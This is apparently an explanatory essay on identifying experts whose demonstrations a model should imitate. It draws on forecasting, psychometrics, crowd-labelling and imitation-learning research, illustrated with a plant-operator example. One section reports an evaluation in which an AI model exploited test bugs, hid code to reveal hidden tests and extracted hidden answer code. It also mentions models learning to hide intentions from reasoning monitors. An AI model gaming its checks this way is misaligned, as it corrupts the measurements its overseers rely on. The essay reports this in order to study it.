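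Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions it had not used to set the weights. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and scored the weighted forecast on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same procedure on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, then on 40 and found none. In his reply, Cooke (2008) called performance on unused questions the most important issue Clemen had raised.

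Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because removing a question lowers the weight of the experts who predicted it best, and the combined forecast is then tested on that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert had given heads an 80% chance and the other 20%, so they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, heads are in the majority, and the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, and the analyst then tests it on the tail that was removed. Removing a head has the reverse effect.

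Colson and Cooke reduced this problem by setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) added 16 studies, bringing the count to 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good, a count that high would occur by chance less than once in five million times.

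However, performance weights won because they gave narrower ranges. They were less well calibrated on the held-out questions, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. That loss is small next to the gaps between individual experts, and the extra information is useful for many decisions. But performance weights are less attractive for a plant where overconfidence is the main concern. Cooke also helped write both of these favourable analyses of his own method. Outside teams have had mixed results, though Colson and Cooke report that some of those teams' software gave different results from the program that practitioners use.

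Performance weights help less with single best guesses. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' middle figures, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. With equal weights on the experts' full ranges, it was only about 1.13 times as large, so most of the gain came from combining full ranges instead of only middle figures.

Cooke and colleagues separately tested whether the experts really differed or some had scored badly by chance. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, so that every "scrambled" expert was a mixture of real ones. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration score would be expected to rank in the top 5% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It ranked there in 20, which is good evidence of lasting differences between people, at least on the seed questions.

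Identifying the best person is much harder. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the experts' weights for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Someone choosing a single expert to imitate could have picked any of those seven, depending on which three questions were left out. The plant's managers could reasonably use ten valves to rule out operators like B, but they would need many more before training a model on the top-ranked operator.

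### Keeping only the demonstrations that worked

Machine-learning developers often select individual demonstrations by their results instead of selecting people. In rejection sampling, they collect several attempts at each problem, check the final results, discard the failures and train the student on the rest. If the plant did this, it would include a weak operator's good decisions in the training data and exclude a strong operator's mistakes, without having to decide who the experts were.

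The method works best on problems that the demonstrators can already solve fairly often. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts survives the filter is:

chance of a usable demonstration = 1 − (1 − q)^k

The chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is 81% when each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, but only 15% when each has a 1% chance. The hardest problems therefore tend to drop out of the training data. For a plant, these problems may be the alarms that matter most.

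When results are better or worse instead of right or wrong, developers can rank demonstrations. They might keep only the best tenth, or use the rankings to train a reward model R, as in RLHF, often by assuming that

P(demonstration 1 ranks above demonstration 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A student trained to score highly on R may outperform every demonstrator, because R captures what separates good attempts from bad ones and may still score attempts accurately when they are better than any in the data. If R is inaccurate for those attempts, the student will learn to produce ones that R scores too highly.

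A third method, return conditioning, uses every demonstration. Developers label each one with the result it achieved (its return) and train the student to predict the action from the situation and the return. When they use the student, they ask for the action that goes with a high return. The student also learns from failed demonstrations, but as examples of what people do when the result is poor.

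Return conditioning can go wrong when results depend on chance. Suppose one in twenty alarms of a certain kind is real. A shutdown always costs $10,000, while a dismissal costs nothing if the alarm is false and $2 million if it is real. Dismissing costs $100,000 on average, so operators should shut down. But only a dismissal can cost nothing, so if the plant asks the student for a result with no losses, the student will dismiss the alarm every time. Rejection sampling would have the same problem if it kept only cases without losses.

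AI laboratories use rejection sampling on a large scale. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes using it to train the reasoning model of the same name. Its researchers had an earlier version of the model attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct answers. They also removed reasoning that was hard to read, such as reasoning that mixed languages. This left about 600,000 examples, and they added about 200,000 on other tasks such as writing. They used the whole set to train DeepSeek-R1 further and to distil its abilities into smaller models.

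### Good results by forbidden routes

Filtering only by results also keeps successes that came from cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In some runs, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

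When METR counted these runs as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. When it discarded them, the figure was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks had no data left. When it counted them as successes, the figure was over 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

This matters to anyone choosing the best model to imitate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would look far stronger. Its ranking depends on how the testers treat cheating, and they can only penalise cheating they notice.

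Filtering for success can also make cheating more common in the training data than it was among the original attempts. Suppose one attempt in ten cheats, and cheating works 90% of the time. On easy tasks, where honest attempts also succeed 90% of the time, cheats make up 10% of the successes. On hard tasks, where honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time, cheats make up half. An operator might likewise get a clean record by raising an alarm's threshold, and a student trained on that record would learn to do the same.

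A result can also be right by accident. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) studied models that solved school-level problems in several written steps. With the best earlier method, 14.0% of the solutions that reached the right answer contained a mistake in the reasoning. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning behind a small language model's correct answers and found that it was faulty more often on harder problems. A student that imitates such a solution may learn two mistakes that cancel out in that problem but will not always cancel out in others.

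### Checking the steps

The obvious remedy is to check both the result and how the candidate reached it. Uesato and colleagues cut the share of correct answers that had faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4% by training their models with feedback on individual steps. Feedback on final answers alone had produced about as many correct answers with less labelling work, so checking steps mostly improved the reasoning, which someone looking only at scores would have missed.

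In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that checking steps can also help in picking right answers. They trained one model to judge solutions step by step and another to judge them by their final results, then had each pick the best of up to 1,860 attempts at each problem in a set of competition mathematics problems. The model that judged steps chose correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the other. Training it took about 800,000 human judgements of single steps, whereas a computer can check final answers against an answer key with almost no human work.

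DeepSeek's researchers tried checking a model's reasoning step by step but gave it up. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was right. Automatic labelling was not good enough, and human labelling was too slow to scale. They also expected a model trained against a step-checking model to learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

The biggest drawback for the plant is that judging an operator's reasoning takes expertise. A manager can see that a pipe did not burst, but only someone who understands alarms can say whether the operator dismissed one for a good reason. If the managers hire someone to check the reasoning, they again have to work out who is an expert. Operators' explanations may also leave out what guided their decisions, as Larrick and Feiler warn, so a strict reviewer could reject a good decision because the operator explained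 it badly.

Some steps are easier to check. The managers can write down forbidden routes in advance, such as changing an alarm's settings or bypassing a safety lock, and search the log for them. They can also see whether the operator opened the trend display before dismissing the alarm. These checks would catch the equivalent of reading the hidden tests, but not an operator who looks at the right display and misreads it.

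Choosing among AI models' demonstrations calls for extra caution. METR, which had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, praises OpenAI for not training the model against that reasoning, because that would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. Developers who keep only demonstrations with clean-looking reasoning may remove some cheating, but they may also favour cheats that don't show up in the reasoning.

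## Finding experts from their judgements alone, without known answers

Scoring people by their results works only if someone eventually learns which decisions were right. For many kinds of judgement, such as grading an essay or setting the length of a prison sentence, nobody ever does. Answers also tend to be missing where people most need an expert.

However, expertise may show in the pattern of a person's answers. Someone can tell that a thermometer is broken without a second one if it gives two very different readings for the same bath, or the same reading for ice and boiling water. Similarly, an operator who calls an alarm urgent on Monday and trivial on Thursday, with identical readings on the screen, must be wrong on one of those days.

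### The CWS index

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau turned this idea into a number in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argue that an expert must respond differently to different cases (discrimination) and similarly to similar ones (consistency). To measure both, the chooser shows each candidate a set of cases, shows the same cases again in a new order, and calculates the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index:

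CWS = variance between different cases / variance between repeats of the same case

To score high on the ratio, a candidate must both rate consistently and distinguish between cases. It is easy to do only one of these, since a candidate can be perfectly consistent by giving every case the same rating, or make the cases look different by scattering ratings widely.

Suppose two operators rate the urgency of three alarms from 0 to 10, and rate them again a week later.

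| | Operator C | Operator D |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | 1, 3 | 3, 7 |
| Slow pressure drift | 6, 4 | 6, 2 |
| Loss of cooling | 7, 9 | 4, 8 |
| Average rating of each alarm | 2, 5, 8 | 5, 4, 6 |
| Variance between alarms | 18 | 2 |
| Variance between repeats | 2 | 8 |
| CWS | 9 | 0.25 |

To calculate the variance between alarms, the managers subtract the operator's overall average, which is 5 for both operators, from each alarm's average. They square the differences, add them up, multiply by the number of repeats (two) and divide by the number of alarms minus one. For Operator C, this gives 2 × (9 + 0 + 9) / 2 = 18. To calculate the variance between repeats, they halve the squared difference between the two ratings of each alarm and average the results. C's two ratings of each alarm differ by 2 and D's differ by 4, so the variance between repeats is 2 for C and 8 for D.

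Three alarms are too few for a reliable test. If ratings were random and followed a bell curve, about 5% of people would score 9 or more, so two of the plant's 40 non-experts could match Operator C by luck. With 30 alarms, such a chance match would almost never happen.

### Arithmetic, golf and air traffic control

Researchers need tasks with known answers to test whether high scorers are better at a task. They calculate the index without those answers and use them only to check it. Weiss and Shanteau report in *Performance Evaluation of Expert Team Members* that the index did "a reasonable job" of capturing expertise in arithmetic and had similar success with golf putting.

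In the arithmetic experiment, 20 students added or multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads after seeing them for three or five seconds. They did 64 problems twice at each of three levels of difficulty. The researchers then ranked the students by CWS and by how close their answers were to the truth. The two rankings correlated at 0.46.

In the golf experiment, 12 experienced golfers each hit 42 putts at a target from nine starting points. To calculate the CWS index, the researchers used only how far each ball rolled, ignoring its direction and the distance to the target. The golfers' rankings by CWS and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.68.

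These results are encouraging for a method that uses no answers, but the samples were small, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.75 for the students and from 0.15 to 0.9 for the golfers. If the measured correlations are accurate, and on the same bell-curve assumption as for the peer ratings, the index would pick the better of two random students about two times in three and the better of two golfers about three times in four.

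Air traffic control is closer to the plant's problem, because serious mistakes are rare. Weiss and Shanteau studied teams of simulated controllers and found that experts made too few errors for error counts to rank them. They therefore calculated CWS from the time aircraft took to cross a controller's sector, which they could measure whether or not anyone made a mistake. CWS fell when researchers added aircraft, and it kept rising during training after error counts had stopped improving. Among professional controllers in high-fidelity simulations, higher scores also went with fewer separation errors, in which aircraft come too close together.

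Researchers chose to measure crossing time only after learning what mattered in the task. A chooser who doesn't know the field could easily measure the wrong thing. For example, the plant's software could record how quickly operators clear each alarm, but operators might consistently clear some kinds of alarm quickly and others slowly without judging any of them well.

### A consistent follower of a wrong rule

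Now suppose Operator E rates the same three alarms in the opposite order: 7 and 9 for the sensor fault, 6 and 4 for the pressure drift, and 1 and 3 for the loss of cooling. E's CWS is also 9, because reversing the ratings changes neither variance. E resembles the astrologer in Larrick and Feiler's example.

The operator who always dismisses one pump's low-flow alarms would also score well, because he consistently treats that pump differently from the others. Weiss and Shanteau present discrimination and consistency as necessary for expertise, so someone who scores well may still not be an expert.

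If operators see the same alarms again too soon, such as the next day, they may remember their first ratings and copy them, which raises their scores without showing any skill.

### Agreement with other candidates

Comparing operators with one another would probably expose Operator E, whose ratings would differ from almost everyone else's. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, worked out when such a comparison identifies the better candidates. They considered yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, then:

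chance of agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If a colleague is right 70% of the time, an operator who is right 90% of the time will agree with that colleague in 66% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree in 54%. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the better operator agrees less often than the worse one, in 42% of cases compared with 48%.

A chooser can therefore pick the candidates who agree most with all the others, as long as the others are right more than half the time on average. Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four existing sets of decisions for which they knew the correct answers.

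| Decision | People | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to recall a woman after a mammogram | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Whether a skin lesion is a melanoma | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Whether a political or economic event will happen | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

They also selected people by their agreement on some cases and measured their accuracy on other cases. Around 20 to 30 decisions were enough to find people who did clearly better than average. This method worked far better than the peer ratings in Burgman's workshops, and it takes little more effort.

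The method worked because good performers made similar judgements, while poor performers made different mistakes from one another. Suppose the plant's ten experts judge 90% of alarms correctly and its 40 non-experts 60%, with independent mistakes. On average, an expert would then agree with colleagues 62% of the time, and a non-expert 53%.

Shared training can reverse this result. Suppose all 40 non-experts learned from one supervisor that low-flow alarms from a certain pump are harmless, and the ten experts know that they aren't. On those alarms, each non-expert agrees with 39 of 49 colleagues (80%) and each expert with only nine (18%). The non-experts will have the higher overall agreement if such alarms make up more than about 13% of the test. Below that, the experts' skill on the other alarms will keep them ahead. But if two operators handle all other alarms equally well, the managers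 would always prefer the one who shares the mistake.

Kurvers and colleagues found a similar limit in their data. People who agreed more with others tended to be more accurate on cases that the majority got right, but not on "wicked" cases, where the majority was wrong. In simulations, the method usually still worked when everyone's decisions were somewhat correlated, but the researchers warn that it can fail when the correlations differ between kinds of case or groups of people. One supervisor's trainees, for example, would be such a group.

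Rare dangers are another problem. If 95% of the test alarms are false, an operator who dismisses every alarm is right 95% of the time and agrees with most colleagues on most alarms. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that a person's accuracy may differ between, say, patients with and without cancer, and suggest extending the method to treat the two groups separately. The plant's managers would need to treat real and false alarms separately, but they would first have to know which alarms were real.

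### Inferring expertise from rankings

Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, developed a method for people who put items in order, as operators would if they ranked ten alarms by urgency. They assume that every item has a position on a line and that this position is the same for everyone. Each person recalls the positions with some random error and ranks the items accordingly:

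recalled position of item i for person j = μᵢ + a random error with standard deviation σⱼ

A computer estimates the positions μ and the error sizes σ together from everyone's rankings. A small σ indicates an expert. If two alarms are one unit apart on the line, a person with a σ of 0.5 puts them in the wrong order about 8% of the time, and a person with a σ of 2 about 36% of the time.

Lee and colleagues gave 70 undergraduates eight ranking tasks. Six tested general knowledge, such as the order of American holidays or the size of countries. The other two asked students to predict the final order of the 32 National Football League teams and the order in which contestants would leave the television show *Survivor*. The correlation between σ and the students' actual errors ranged from 0.56 to 0.95 on the knowledge tasks and was 0.72 for football and 0.40 for *Survivor*. When students rated their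 own knowledge beforehand, the correlation between those ratings and accuracy never exceeded 0.31.

This method needs no repeated questions, which is an advantage over the CWS index. The index's formula contains no known answers, contrary to another objection from Lee and colleagues, but whoever sets the test must choose cases that really differ. Machine-learning researchers have extended the idea of inferring skill to models that estimate each demonstrator's expertise while learning from all of them.

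The positions on the line show what the group believes, whether or not it is true. If most operators think a low-flow alarm is harmless, the computer will place it near the bottom and assign a large σ to the expert who ranks it at the top. Lee and colleagues say their approach is unlikely to work when most people share a false belief or when several different answers are justified. The approach also compares candidates only with one another, so the best of 50 poor operators would still have the smallest σ.

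### The surprisingly popular rule

Choosing by agreement penalises a minority that knows something the majority does not. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find the minority's answer when it is right. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

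Suppose the managers ask all 50 operators whether the pump's low-flow alarm is harmless. Thirty-five say yes and predict, on average, that 90% of operators will say yes. The other 15 say no because they once saw the pump taken apart and know that the alarm is genuine. They know that few colleagues have seen this, so they predict that 75% will say yes. The average prediction is (35 × 90 + 15 × 75) / 50 = 85.5%, but only 70% say yes. "No" gets 30% of the votes, compared with a predicted 14.5%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer.

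Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work by imagining two worlds. In one, the answer is yes and 90% of people say yes. In the other, the answer is no, but 60% still say yes. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If the answer is no, the actual share is 60%, below the average prediction.

Giving more weight to confident people cannot replace asking people to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model of two questions about American state capitals. Ideal reasoners give exactly the same votes and levels of confidence on both questions, even though the correct answers differ.

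| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

They then tested the rule on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that votes would split almost evenly.

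The artworks show how voting can waste expertise. The average art professional had about a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 piece at more than $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only about 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule reduced the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

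The rule chooses answers, so a plant that wants to choose people needs another step. The managers could score the operators against the surprisingly popular answers, used as a provisional answer key, or train the model on those answers directly. A 2013 version of the work identified experts by how well they predicted other people's answers. *When are Experts Wiser than the Crowd?* (2017), a university thesis, repeated that study and found the experts' answer about as good as the group's on state capitals and worse on a question about a jar of beans. One thesis is weak evidence, but it is a reason for more caution in picking people this way than in picking answers.

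The method also needs some adaptation for rankings, because ten alarms can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways and nobody could predict how many colleagues would choose each ranking. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore limits each person's prediction to a single top item or a single ranking.

Prelec and colleagues' rule guarantees the best answer the available evidence supports, but only if people reason as their model assumes. If the supervisor trained all 50 operators, there may be no informed minority for the rule to find. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the rule also assumes people don't answer strategically.

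A misinformed minority can cause the opposite failure. Suppose five operators believe that a nearby radio mast sets off an alarm. The other 45 have never heard this theory. They correctly say that the alarm is genuine and predict that 98% of operators will agree. The five know that their view is unusual and predict that 90% will call the alarm genuine. The average prediction is 97.2%, but only 90% say that the alarm is genuine, so the radio mast becomes the surprisingly popular answer. The guarantee does not apply here because the 45 did not know how common the theory was, but the managers would see the same pattern as when the minority is right.

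### Experts who disagree and change their minds

Each case so far has had one fixed right answer. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where that is doubtful. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored computer-generated business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers then tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores.

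About three months later, Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some proposals again. Of the new scores, 37.5% were unchanged, 37.5% were one point higher and 25% were one point lower. The exact percentages mean little, because they do not report the number of scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight.

Even so, experts clearly can change their scores, and the CWS index counts every change as inconsistency, even when the expert has learned something in the meantime. This need not lower an expert's CWS much. If an expert's average scores for different proposals had a standard deviation of one point, the rate of change that Lin and colleagues found would still give a CWS of 6.4. An expert who gave most proposals nearly the same score would have a much lower CWS.

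Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to explain their standards. When they added an expert's stated criteria to information about that expert's background, the model became less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. They suggest that some expert judgement is hard to put into words, and that the experts may have rationalised their scores afterwards. This is a reason to study judgements instead of explanations. But the researchers used only one small model and one method of adding the information, and a more capable model might have used the criteria better.

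They conclude that experts can disagree for legitimate reasons, and that a model may do better to represent several views than to imitate one "correct" expert. But without known answers, they could not tell legitimate disagreement from mistakes. At the plant, there is one right answer to whether a pipe is about to burst, but not to how many needless shutdowns to accept to prevent one accident. If a few operators are more cautious than their colleagues for good reasons, selecting by agreement will tend to exclude them.

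### Using the signs to exclude candidates

Defenders of the CWS index can reply that it can still rule out non-experts, even though it cannot confirm that someone is an expert. Operator D's ratings varied more between repeats of the same alarm than between different alarms. If the same happens on a longer test, the managers can rule D out without knowing how urgent any of the alarms were.

Suppose they set a cut-off that 95% of experts and half of the non-experts pass. On average, they would exclude 20 non-experts and only half an expert, raising the share of experts among the remaining candidates from 20% to 32%. That is a good result for a test that takes little effort. But the remaining non-experts would include those who make the same errors consistently, and these are the errors a student copies most faithfully.

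The reply works less well for agreement, because an expert doesn't have to agree with anyone. Excluding the operators who disagree most with their colleagues would remove careless ones, but it would also remove an operator who had worked out that everyone else at the plant was wrong about a pump.

The managers can avoid some of this loss by using the two signs together. Operators who contradict both themselves and their colleagues are poor candidates. An operator who is consistent but often disagrees with everyone else may be following a wrong rule or know something the others don't. The managers cannot tell which from the ratings, but they can see which alarms the operators disagree about and pay an engineer to take those pumps and sensors apart first.

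## Learning from many demonstrators instead of choosing one

The managers could also train the student on all 50 operators instead of looking for the best one. An operator who is excellent with pumps may be poor with compressors, and a student that copies only him will be poor with compressors too. Mistakes also cancel out when different people make different ones. If the operators' mistakes are independent and their accuracies are the same as before (90% for the ten experts and 60% for the 40 non-experts), a majority vote of all 50 will be right about 99% of the time. That is more accurate than any single expert, and the managers don't need to know who the experts are.

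An experiment with a robot arm gives this idea some support. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of six people steering the arm to put a nut on a rod. Two were good, two were middling and two were poor. A standard imitation method succeeded 66% of the time when it learned from the two good operators alone and 78% when it learned from all six. The gain may come from having three times as many demonstrations, but anyone who selects exemplars has to discard data.

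During training, a computer may also be able to work out who is good at what, without the known answers that Cooke's performance weights require.

### When a student outperforms all its demonstrators

A student trained by ordinary imitation on all 50 logs learns how often operators chose each action and then chooses actions with the same frequencies, rather than always taking the most common one. In the example above, it would be right 66% of the time, the operators' average. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that such a student can't beat its best demonstrator even with unlimited data, provided that every demonstrator is equally likely to have handled each case.

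Developers can make the student follow the majority by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours the most likely action. At a temperature of 1, the student keeps the frequencies it learned. At 0.5, a 66–34 split becomes about 79–21. Near 0, the student almost always takes the most likely action.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained each model only on games from the website Lichess by players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the players' ratings, the rules or the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and if they blunder at different moments, most of them still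 play a good move in any given position.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues connect this to a lack of diversity in its data, because a vote removes only the mistakes that the voters don't share. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that diverse data helps. They list three ways a model can outperform its sources: cancelling out their errors in this way, selecting among their skills, and generalising beyond them.

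Voting makes shared mistakes worse. If only the ten experts act on the low-flow alarms that the supervisor taught everyone else to dismiss, a student that copies the operators' frequencies will act on 20% of those alarms, but at a temperature near 0 it will act on none.

### Estimating skill and answers together

A majority vote counts every operator equally. To give better operators more weight without an answer key, a computer can estimate the answers and the operators' skill together. Dawid and Skene published a procedure for this in 1979. It starts with a guess at the answers, uses the guess to estimate each person's error rate, uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Beliaev and colleagues cite the procedure as the basis of later work on labels from crowds.

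Suppose operators A, B and C each classify the same 100 alarms as real or false. They all agree on 45. A disagrees with the other two on 13, and B and C each do so on 21.

The computer first assumes that the majority is always right. A sided with the majority 87 times, and B and C did so 79 times each, so it estimates their accuracy at 87%, 79% and 79%. It then reconsiders the 13 alarms on which A stood alone:

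odds that A is right = (0.87/0.13) / ((0.79/0.21) × (0.79/0.21)) = 0.47

That is a probability of 32%. The computer credits A with about a third of a correct answer for each of these alarms, and B and C with the other two thirds. After doing the same for the other 87 alarms, it updates its accuracy estimates and starts the next round.

| Round | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C | Probability that A is right when alone |
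|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 62% |

From the seventh round, A's opinion outweighs those of B and C together. The data supported this from the start, because B and C disagree with each other on 42 alarms but each disagrees with A on only 34. If the final estimates are correct, following the majority gives the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 90% for following A. For simplicity, the example assumes that half the alarms are real and that each operator is equally accurate on real and false ones. The full procedure also estimates the share of alarms that are real and each operator's accuracy on each kind.

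The procedure also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If B and C had learned everything from the same supervisor and always gave the same answer, which was right 70% of the time, the computer would rate them both as 100% accurate. It would rate A, who is right 90% of the time, as 66% accurate.

### Skill that varies by situation

Operators at a real plant rarely judge the same 100 alarms, and one person's accuracy may differ between pumps and compressors. Beliaev and colleagues extend the idea to this case with a method that needs only a log of who did what in which situation. It simultaneously learns how to act well and how skilled the demonstrators are.

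The method describes each situation by the skills it calls for and each demonstrator by the skills they have. From the match between the two, it calculates an expertise level ρ between 0 and 1 for that person in that situation. It then assumes that:

chance of an action = ρ × (chance that an ideal operator takes it) + (1 − ρ) / (number of possible actions)

An operator with a ρ of 0.7 who can act at once, wait or dismiss therefore takes the best action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Training adjusts the ideal operator and every operator's skill to make the log as probable as possible. If every ρ were 1, this would be ordinary behaviour cloning.

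Beliaev and colleagues compared their method with others in 23 settings, including simulated mazes, the robot arm and chess endgames. It did better in 21 of them, by 7% on average. It also correctly ranked five groups of chess players by skill without using their ratings, although its estimates for the top two groups were almost identical.

Only one of the experiments let skill vary by situation. In it, three simulated demonstrators each specialised in one of three tasks and acted at random some of the time in the other two. The scores run from 0 to about 1.

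| How often specialists acted well outside their speciality | Best demonstrator | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Combining the specialists helped a great deal when each was nearly useless outside one task, but once they were fairly good at everything, copying the best one would have worked better.

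Some of the method's advantage must also come from something other than recognising experts. In one maze, all ten demonstrators were nearly perfect, so there were no differences in skill to discover, yet the method scored 0.94 and behaviour cloning scored 0.63. With recordings from all six people, the robot arm did no better with the new method than with the standard one.

The formula's main weakness for the plant is its last term, which treats every mistake as a random choice. An operator who always dismisses one pump's alarms isn't choosing at random, and if enough colleagues do the same, the method will learn that dismissing them is ideal.

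### Telling which group is the good one

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) allow for mistakes that follow a pattern. They treat each demonstrator's log as a mix of good and poor actions, and define expertise as the share of good ones. Their method estimates each demonstrator's expertise and the probability that each action is good, without anyone labeling actions beforehand.

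A program first learns to guess which demonstrator produced each action. An action that is more typical of demonstrators with high expertise is probably good, so the program can use estimates of expertise to score actions. It can then re-estimate each person's expertise by counting how many of their actions score above 50%. It starts with random estimates of expertise and alternates between these two steps, much like Dawid and Skene's procedure. The student then practises in a simulator, where it earns rewards for high-scoring actions.

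Pan and colleagues tested this with six simulated demonstrators controlling simulated robots. When the share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, the estimates of that share were off by less than half a percentage point. The student earned at least twice as much reward as students trained by rival methods on all the mixed data, and about as much as one trained only on the good actions. Some of the rival methods, including Beliaev's, learned from the recordings without practice.

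In a test where every demonstrator was poor, with just 5–15% good actions, only 43–79% of the actions that the method initially labelled good were actually good. Relabelling during practice raised this to 88% or more.

However, the program may separate good actions from poor ones perfectly but swap their labels. Pan and colleagues therefore have an expert check the labels of five actions, and they reverse all the labels if most of the five are wrong. Checking only one action worked about as well.

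More unlabelled data would not remove the need for this check. If G is the pattern of good actions and B the pattern of poor ones, then the log of demonstrator i, whose expertise is α, looks like this:

log of demonstrator i = αᵢ × G + (1 − αᵢ) × B

Swapping the names, so that B is the good pattern and each α becomes 1 − α, doesn't change the logs the formula predicts. The data are equally likely under both readings, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as with an uninformative test. Likewise, the three operators' answers fit accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, and fit 10%, 30% and 30% equally well if every correct answer is reversed.

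Methods that seem to avoid this problem use an assumption to choose between the readings. Dawid and Skene's procedure, when it starts from a majority vote, relies on most people usually being right. Beliaev and colleagues assume that experts act alike and non-experts act at random. These assumptions are often reasonable, but they fail when operators share a false belief about a pump.

If the program has separated the groups well, the managers could settle the question with a single alarm whose cause engineers have since confirmed, which is far less than they would need to score 50 operators. But if they put five such questions to an operator who is right 60% of the time, they would choose the wrong reading about a third of the time, and the student would learn to imitate the poor actions. Real operators can also go wrong in many ways, whereas Pan's simulated demonstrators all blended the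 same good pattern with the same poor one.

Rough comparisons can also break the symmetry. Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback*, assume that a judge who sees two demonstrations can pick out the expert's when the other comes from a non-expert. If both come from experts or both from non-experts, the judge picks at random. The picks go into one pool and the rejects into another. If 20% of the demonstrations come from experts, the first pool will be 36% expert and the second 4%. The expert pattern is then:

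expert pattern = 3 × first pool − 2 × second pool

Suppose operators shut down in 38.8% of the cases in the first pool and 13.2% in the second. The formula gives 3 × 38.8 − 2 × 13.2 = 90, so experts shut down 90% of the time, far more often than the operators in either pool. Cai and colleagues also show how to estimate the share of experts when nobody knows it. But a manager who can't tell an expert's demonstration from a non-expert's would produce two pools with the same mixture, and would learn nothing by subtracting one from the other.

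### Inferring what the demonstrators want

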